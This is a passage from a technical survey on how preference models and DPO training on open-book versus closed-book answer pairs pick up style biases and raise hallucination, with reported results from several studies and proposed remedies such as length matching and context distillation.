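Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated the effect of individual answer features. They had a model rewrite an answer to be longer, more list-like, heavier on jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and meant everything else to stay the same. Because rewriting also changes a text in unintended ways, they rewrote the result again to remove the feature and compared the two rewrites. They then collected human preferences for 100 pairs per feature and tested four preference models and three large judge models.

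The preference models favored the list-like version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%. Lists were a mild problem because people liked them too, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon. Vagueness is especially relevant to open-book training because these models overrate text like the closed-book answer about the seven-day workweek, which offers general beliefs and calls for more research. Training on pairs in which a specific open-book answer is preferred to that kind of answer could help correct the error.

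Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these habits in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four preference models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. The imbalance for jargon was smaller, at 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a preference model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Training seems to turn a moderate imbalance in the data into a stronger preference in the model. In open-book data, the imbalance for citation marks can be close to total.

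Users share some of these preferences. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues analyzed, users preferred longer answers, though the effect was about half as strong for factual lookups. Users also reward irrelevant citations, so a preference model trained on their votes would learn some of the same style cues.

Human writing that departs from standard English may face a further penalty. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate a benchmark's prompts and answers into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. The accuracy of 17 preference models fell by four percentage points on average, and all 17 scored the translated answers lower than the originals. But the translations sounded only moderately natural. On pairs in which people wrote both versions, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the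 African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference. These pairs were mostly tweets and had no prompts, whereas preference models normally score answers to prompts. The lower scores for translated text could partly be due to unnatural wording, but a penalty for such wording would still matter to people whose forum answers are phrased unusually.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

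Graded margins seem to have overcorrected for merged answers. GPT-4 chose the merged answer in 77.5% of pairs. The Llama model trained with GPT-4's margins chose it in 59%, almost as far below GPT-4's rate as the constant-margin model was above it. If the merged answer is better in about 95% of pairs, the graded-margin model's error is much larger than the constant-margin model's. Graded margins also pass the judge's preferences on to the trained model, and they require a call to a strong model for each question.

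A model that merges users' answers keeps more of what people know than one that writes from memory. In the conference example, ChatGPT's closed-book answer suggested that the organizers want to check whether the paper is under review elsewhere, and missed the reasons users had given. Merging doesn't keep the users' voices, though, and if merged answers always win, the preference model learns to recognize who wrote the text. A developer could also merge two poor community answers and use the result as the rejected text against a good one, so that machine text loses some comparisons for a reason unrelated to its style.

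Matching style across the pair directly weakens the cue. A language model could rewrite the community answer in the same register as the open-book one, or rewrite both. Franzone and colleagues gained about 20 points of accuracy on their legal test by matching length and structure, but both of their answers were already machine-written. Human text is harder to rewrite safely. According to research summarized in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, even light editing by a language model can change a text's meaning and voice. In *LLM or Human?*, abstracts shrank from 189 tokens to 143 on average when a model rewrote them, so they may have lost some content too. Rewriting can easily turn a first-person report of a drug's effects into a general statement about the drug. A preference model trained only on rewritten community answers also gets no training on scoring the originals.

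Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a related remedy, training the preference models further on added pairs in which the wordier, vaguer or otherwise exaggerated version is the rejected answer. The gap between the models' and people's rates of preferring exaggerated answers fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The models' disagreement with people on individual pairs fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, so they became less biased on average but not much better at judging particular answers. This method also requires the developer to name the cues in advance, and machine text probably differs from human text in ways nobody has listed.

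Removing citation marks is easy, but names, figures, formality and length remain as cues. Removing the marks also deletes the link between a claim and its passage, which a preference model needs to check the evidence. A better option for open-book pairs is to put the same kind of citation marks in both answers and make only one set correct.

Keeping human answers among the preferred examples helps only if they are preferred over machine-written ones. Top community answers were preferred in hundreds of thousands of pairs in the 2023 data, but the rejected answers also came from the community, so authorship didn't distinguish the two. The training data still needs pairs in which a good human answer is preferred over a fluent but worse machine answer. Annotators without knowledge of the subject can't reliably supply these, as their mistakes on corrupted answers show. Experts or the people who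 asked the questions could, but using them would bring back some of the cost that labels by construction were meant to avoid.

Language models are also increasingly shaping the answers collected as human-written. Liu studies the spread of words typical of language models on Stack Exchange, where model text was forbidden, and found in earlier work that answers on technical sites grew longer after ChatGPT's release. A developer who wants community answers that people certainly wrote can use posts from before November 2022, but those posts won't cover anything newer.

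Testing on human-only pairs would show whether synthetic training has damaged the ranking of community answers, but it can miss a large bias between human and synthetic text, as results from the Llama models show. General benchmarks don't fill this gap. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), about 70% of the prompts come from real users, but the answers come mostly from 20 language models. The benchmark does include a useful set of questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good preference model should score the correct answers close together and all of them above the wrong ones. A developer could test for authorship bias in the same way, by collecting human and machine answers that experts consider equally good and checking that their scores are close. The developer could also report accuracy separately for pairs in which the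 human answer is better and pairs in which the machine answer is better.

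## Training the answering model on the same pairs

A developer who has pairs of open-book and closed-book answers can use DPO to train the answering model on them directly, without a preference model. Any style cues in the pairs then affect what users read. The answering model also has to write the preferred answer without the passages it was based on, which is a problem even when every label is right.

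Let $C$ be the evidence passages. The two answers come from different prompts:

$$y^+ \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x, C), \qquad y^- \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

But the DPO loss uses $\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ and $\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$, which are not conditioned on the passages $C$. Given only the question, the model therefore becomes more likely after training to write an answer that it originally took from the passages.

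Suppose the question asks for a biography of an obscure stage actor. The open-book answer begins "He was born in Leeds on 14 March 1931", because a passage gives the date. The closed-book answer begins "He was an English actor who worked in the 1950s". A preference model can safely learn that the first opening is better, because it only judges finished answers and can have the passages while judging them.

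The answering model learns the actor's birthday from this pair, which helps only with questions about him. It also learns to open a biography with an exact place and date. When a user asks about a different obscure actor whose birthday it hasn't learned, the model will still write an exact date, which will almost certainly be wrong, whereas a vaguer sentence would have been true.

### Biographies with and without Wikipedia

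Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FLAME* with a pilot study of Llama-2 7B, an open Meta model from 2023. They chose biographies because Wikipedia covers public figures well and most facts about a person are undisputed. They used 500 people for training and 183 others for testing. Biographies of five of the 500 served as examples in the prompt. For each of the other 495, the model wrote ten biographies from memory and ten with Wikipedia passages in its prompt.

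They scored the results with FActScore, which splits an answer into short factual statements and has software check each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of supported statements, averaged over the set of answers $Y$:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\frac{\text{supported facts in } y}{\text{all facts in } y}$$

The original version lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten facts, but Lin and colleagues leave out this penalty. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less, so the counts of right and wrong facts are useful too. Only the model in the table's second row had passages when it wrote the test biographies.

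| Model | FActScore | Right facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own closed-book answers | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on open-book answers | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own answers ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, open-book preferred to closed-book | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

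Passages raised the score by 16 points (first two rows), so the label was sound on average. But DPO on those pairs cut the score to 23.5. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers and uses no rejected answers, did much less damage. The model fine-tuned on open-book examples scored 2.2 points below the one trained on its own answers. With 183 biographies and no published error bars, that difference could be due to chance.

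The DPO model stated 11.2 more wrong facts per biography than the model fine-tuned on open-book answers, and 0.8 fewer right ones. It still recalled most of what it could before, but it also made up many false facts.

### Unknown facts or a borrowed style

Lin and colleagues think the open-book answers probably contain information the model doesn't have, so that training on them encourages it to state things it is unsure of. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites four earlier papers for the similar claim that training on unfamiliar facts may increase hallucination (confidently stating false claims).

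Another possible explanation is that the model learns the style of a sourced answer, including its exactness. The pilot didn't control for style or length, so it can't rule this out.

The fine-tuning results are some evidence for the style explanation. Both kinds of training used the same unfamiliar facts, but the large drop came only when DPO contrasted the open-book answers with the model's own. But Lin and colleagues describe DPO as further fine-tuning, so the DPO model had presumably trained on the open-book answers twice.

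If style was responsible, the number of facts alone doesn't explain it, because on the test people the base model stated about 35 facts per biography with passages and 36 without. After DPO it stated about 48. DPO can push the model past the preferred answers because it rewards a wider gap between the two answers and never requires the model to match the preferred one. If open-book answers are more exact, training can make the model more exact than they are.

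A larger experiment in the same paper suggests that changing how much a model writes can make it less accurate even when training introduces no unfamiliar facts. Llama-2 70B scored 53.1 on biographies with five examples in its prompt. It scored 44.7 after fine-tuning on human-written answers to general requests, and 48.5 after fine-tuning on its own answers. A model's own answers can hardly teach it new facts, so something else must explain the 4.6-point drop from the five-example score. Wrong facts rose from 13.5 to 20.6 per biography and correct ones from 15.3 to 19.6, so the most likely cause is that the model was saying more.

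*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives a third explanation, which is that new facts interfere with similar facts the model already stores, and the model forgets more when the facts overlap more. Interference probably contributes little to the biography result, because the model produced nearly as many correct facts after DPO as before.

The unknown-facts and style explanations also overlap, because exact names and dates are part of the style of a sourced answer, and a model that doesn't know them can imitate that style only by guessing. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A developer should remove anything the model can't recall from the preferred answers if the problem is unknown facts, or make the preferred and rejected answers alike in everything except accuracy if the problem is style.

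### When the model already has the facts

One way to separate the explanations is to teach the model the facts before applying DPO. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) did this in *Style-Debiased DPO*, although their aim was to update a model's knowledge. They first trained models on large amounts of synthetic text about a set of documents. They then built preference pairs, closely similar to open-book and closed-book pairs, in which the preferred answer came from the source material and the rejected one was the model's own answer from memory.

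Most of the rejected answers were right. On QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories and articles, a judge model found about two-thirds of them factually correct. On AToKE, which asks about facts that change over time, it found 85% of Llama's rejected answers correct. In one pair, the question is how the last man on Earth, a character in a story, reacts to the Chrysler Building. Both answers say he finds its grandeur meaningless without people, but the preferred answer has 76 words and the rejected one has 116. Because the two make the same point, DPO mostly trains the model to word its answer differently, and it also makes a correct answer less probable.

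The remedy is to reverse the pairs in which the rejected answer is right. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, and $p$ the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. The loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong}\\[2pt] -w\,\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta) & \text{if the rejected answer is right}\end{cases} \qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

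Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate this with five pairs. All five differ by one unit of style, and two also differ by one unit of fact. So $p$ is 2/5, and $w$ is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Total push on style | Total push on fact |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them (ordinary DPO) | 5 | 2 |
| Drop them | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse them with weight 2/3 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 | 2 |

Dropping the style-only pairs still leaves some training pressure on style, because the two remaining pairs also differ in style. Reversing the three instead would, in theory, remove that pressure entirely. This cancellation assumes that style has an equally strong effect in every pair, and it holds only on average and at the start of training.

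On AToKE, a model has to give the fact that was true at a given time, such as whether Brian Kidd played for Manchester United or Arsenal. The table shows overall accuracy for three models.

| Model | Rejected answers that were right | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
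| Gemma4-E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Ordinary DPO did the most damage where most rejected answers were correct, and almost none where most were wrong. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Qwen lost more than twice as much as Llama despite having nearly the same share of correct rejected answers. But the losses can't come mainly from unfamiliar facts, because the models had already answered most of these questions correctly. Evidently, DPO on pairs that differ mainly in style can make a model worse at stating facts it has already learned.

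On QuALITY, style-debiased DPO improved accuracy less than its best score suggests. Before DPO, a Llama-3 8B model chose the right option 56.2% of the time. Ordinary DPO with standard settings lowered this to 52.8% at best, and more careful settings barely changed it. Style-debiased DPO reached 59.2%, but that is the best checkpoint's score on the test questions. At the end of training, three runs averaged 56.8%, a gain of only 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs. SamPO, which corrects only for length, reached 57.3%. The difference between 57.3% and 59.2% is about as large as the variation between the best checkpoints of different runs, so it's unclear whether correcting for style as a whole works better than correcting for length alone.

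Style also changed. The QuALITY model's average output grew from 28 words to 200 at the best checkpoint and 382 at the end, when 14% of outputs repeated text until they hit the length limit. The rejected answers were longer than the preferred ones in nearly every pair, so reversing the pairs taught the model to write longer answers. A language model judged all factual agreement, and the researchers tested no model with more than eight billion parameters.

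These results show that style can do harm even without unknown facts, but they don't show that it caused the drop in the biography pilot. The AToKE questions cover facts that the model trained on, whereas Lin and colleagues tested people who were absent from the training pairs. The damage also differed, since the biography model mostly added false claims. A direct test would be to rewrite the model's own biographies in the style of the open-book ones, without adding facts, and use those as the preferred answers. If FActScore still fell sharply, style would be the main cause.

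### Training with the passages in the prompt

Much of the objection no longer applies if the answering model will have passages when users ask questions. The developer can then put the same kind of passages in the training prompt, so that DPO raises $\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x, C)$. The actor's birthday is now in the prompt, and the model learns to look for a date there. The closed-book answer also becomes a more sensible negative, because it is an example of an answer that ignores available evidence.

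Earlier examples of training with documents also suggest this. After training, the IBM researchers' Mistral model answered that its document didn't give a river's temperature, instead of inventing one. Köksal and colleagues also improved small models' use of passages, though with supervised fine-tuning. Neither project compared the same model trained on the same open-book and closed-book pairs with and without passages, which is needed to measure how much of the harm disappears.

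*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that applies this logic to individual words. In MIRROR, a system for personalized writing, only the teacher model is given a reference answer. A variant, MIRROR-F, also teaches selected words from the reference, but only those that appear in the context of the model being trained. For an open-book answer, this would mean teaching the actor's date of birth only when a passage in the prompt contains it.

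Training has to match the conditions of use, whether the context is present or missing. *When Context Returns* (2026) studies models trained to behave as if their prompt included a missing context, and tests them with that context restored. It finds that imitating the teacher well isn't enough for robust behaviour, and adds a separate training objective to keep the model stable when the context returns.

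Many assistants search for only some questions. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 14% of the prompts in the comparison by Amani and colleagues. A model trained on detailed answers with passages might also give exact dates when it answers without searching. Some training prompts should therefore have no passages or insufficient ones, and their preferred answers should include only what the model can support.

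### The model's own answers, scored against evidence

The objection is also weaker when evidence is used only to rank answers that the model wrote without it. In the biography pilot, Lin and colleagues scored the ten closed-book biographies of each person with FActScore and formed every possible pair, up to 45 per person. DPO on these pairs raised the score to 41.6, compared with 37.9 for the model fine-tuned on its own answers. The gain is modest, but the model stated more correct facts and fewer wrong ones. Both answers in a pair come from the same model and prompt, so the preferred one contains little that the model couldn't already write, and the two differ less in style.

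They then applied this to general requests with Llama-2 70B. A language model first classified each request by whether it needed facts. A story about a pig on the Moon, for example, does not. For the factual requests, a checker used retrieved passages to score several of Llama-2's own answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. They discarded a pair if the two answers differed too much in how well they followed the request. They fine-tuned the model on its own answers to factual requests and on human answers to the rest.

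The resulting model scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for the model with standard training, and a judge model rated the two about equally helpful. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, and the new one wrote a shorter answer. For the well-known actor Ji Sung, both wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. The factuality checker was crude, because its ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

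The standard model's pairs also came from its own answers, so using self-generated pairs isn't enough to prevent an increase in factual errors. The scorer rated how well each answer followed the request and tended to favor longer answers. DPO on those pairs raised the number of wrong facts per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. A preference model that rewards detail regardless of accuracy would presumably have the same effect.

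Checking facts has the opposite bias. Removing false statements shortens an answer, so the more accurate of two answers tends to be the shorter one, and DPO learns to write less. Chen and colleagues therefore match the lengths. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each question, after a stretch of reasoning, and used web searches to check the claims. From the possible pairs, they chose the one with the largest gap in the share of supported claims, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and the lengths satisfied

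$$\left|1-\frac{l^+}{l^-}\right| \le 0.1$$

where $l^+$ and $l^-$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. A 185-word answer can be paired with a 200-word one, but not with a 230-word one. This left 3,700 pairs.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The last column shows GPT-4o's comparison of each trained model's answers with the original model's.

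| Model | Supported claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | Not applicable |
| Fine-tuned on its own best answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| + DPO on length-matched pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| + online reinforcement learning instead of DPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Length-matched DPO greatly reduced false claims without making the answers less detailed than the original model's. But GPT-4o usually preferred the original answers. One possible reason is that the DPO model's answers included irrelevant facts, as FactGRPO's biographies did. In an early reinforcement learning experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

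In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and learns from their scores. The reward for the version in the table was

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{better than a reference answer}]$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. The 1 in the denominator makes very short answers less attractive. A single true claim earns 0.5, while 30 true claims out of 40 earn 0.73. A judge model decides whether the answer is better than the reference, which discourages irrelevant facts.

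Online training accounts for only part of the improvement over DPO. When Chen and colleagues removed the judge's term, GPT-4o preferred the online model's answers 43.5% of the time, 5.7 points above the rate for DPO. The term added another 10.9 points. Requiring the two answers in each DPO pair to be equally relevant might recover some of that gain. The researchers didn't have people check the results, so all the figures depend on automatic fact-checkers and judges.

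### A teacher with the document

Scoring the model's own answers can't teach it anything new, because the model supplies all the content. If the aim is for the model to learn the documents' contents, a copy with the document in its prompt can act as the teacher for a student without it. In the simplest version, fine-tuning on open-book answers, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to reproduce it. In newer versions, the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it.

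Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,C,y_{<t})\big]\right]$$

The student $\pi_\theta$ writes an answer $y$ from the question alone. At each position $t$, the loss compares the student's next-token probabilities with those of the teacher $\pi_T$, which has the context $C$ as well as the student's text so far, $y_{<t}$. If the student has written "He was born in" and gives London the highest probability, a teacher with the right passage in $C$ shifts the probability toward Leeds. The rest of the sentence is still in the student's own words, so the student doesn't learn to copy another style.

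In one test, the context was a set of instructions for answering medical questions. Llama-3.2-3B got 59.4% right without the instructions and 66.4% with them in its prompt. Without the instructions, it got 71.0% after training on teacher-written answers and 76.3% after training on its own corrected answers. The two methods also use different measures of the gap between teacher and student, so the 5.3-point difference isn't due only to who wrote the text. The other tests involved mathematics, games and safety instructions, where the model learns a way of working more than facts from documents.

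In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how a model learns from documents, including a fictional company's internal memo and Wikipedia articles on disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. Learning from the student's own text reached higher accuracy on the Wikipedia questions than learning from teacher-written text, but it needed more training. Teacher-written text reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth as many training tokens.

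One reason is that a student without the document soon drifts into generalities. When asked about the company's marketing team, it begins "Marketing team is" and continues with a generic description, while the teacher would have named the team's leadership. Once the student has written a few generic words, even a teacher with the memo predicts mostly the same continuation, so it has little to correct. Talaei and colleagues therefore have the teacher write the next token wherever the two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. On the memo, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training and 1% to 5% by the end. This method used 38% to 69% fewer training tokens than training on the student's text alone, and its accuracy on the three sets of questions stayed within 1.4 points.

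They also measured side effects by training Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is one of the six general tests.

| Who wrote the training text | Chemistry | TruthfulQA | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2% | 47.9% | 66.0% |
| Teacher | 65.3% | 41.1% | 59.3% |
| Student | 71.0% | 43.1% | 61.5% |
| Student, with the teacher stepping in | 73.5% | 44.7% | 64.6% |

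All three trained models used the same loss, so this comparison isolates the effect of authorship better than the medical comparison does. The model trained on teacher-written text lost the most truthfulness and learned the least chemistry. This mildly supports the style explanation, because the teacher had the same information each time. But even the best method lost 3.2 points on TruthfulQA, and differences of a point or two on such a small test could be chance.

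None of these distillation tests counts false claims about subjects outside the training material, where the biography model did so badly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* comes closer, reporting that self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while hallucinating less about facts it learned before. That result doesn't show what such a model writes about a person it has never learned anything about.
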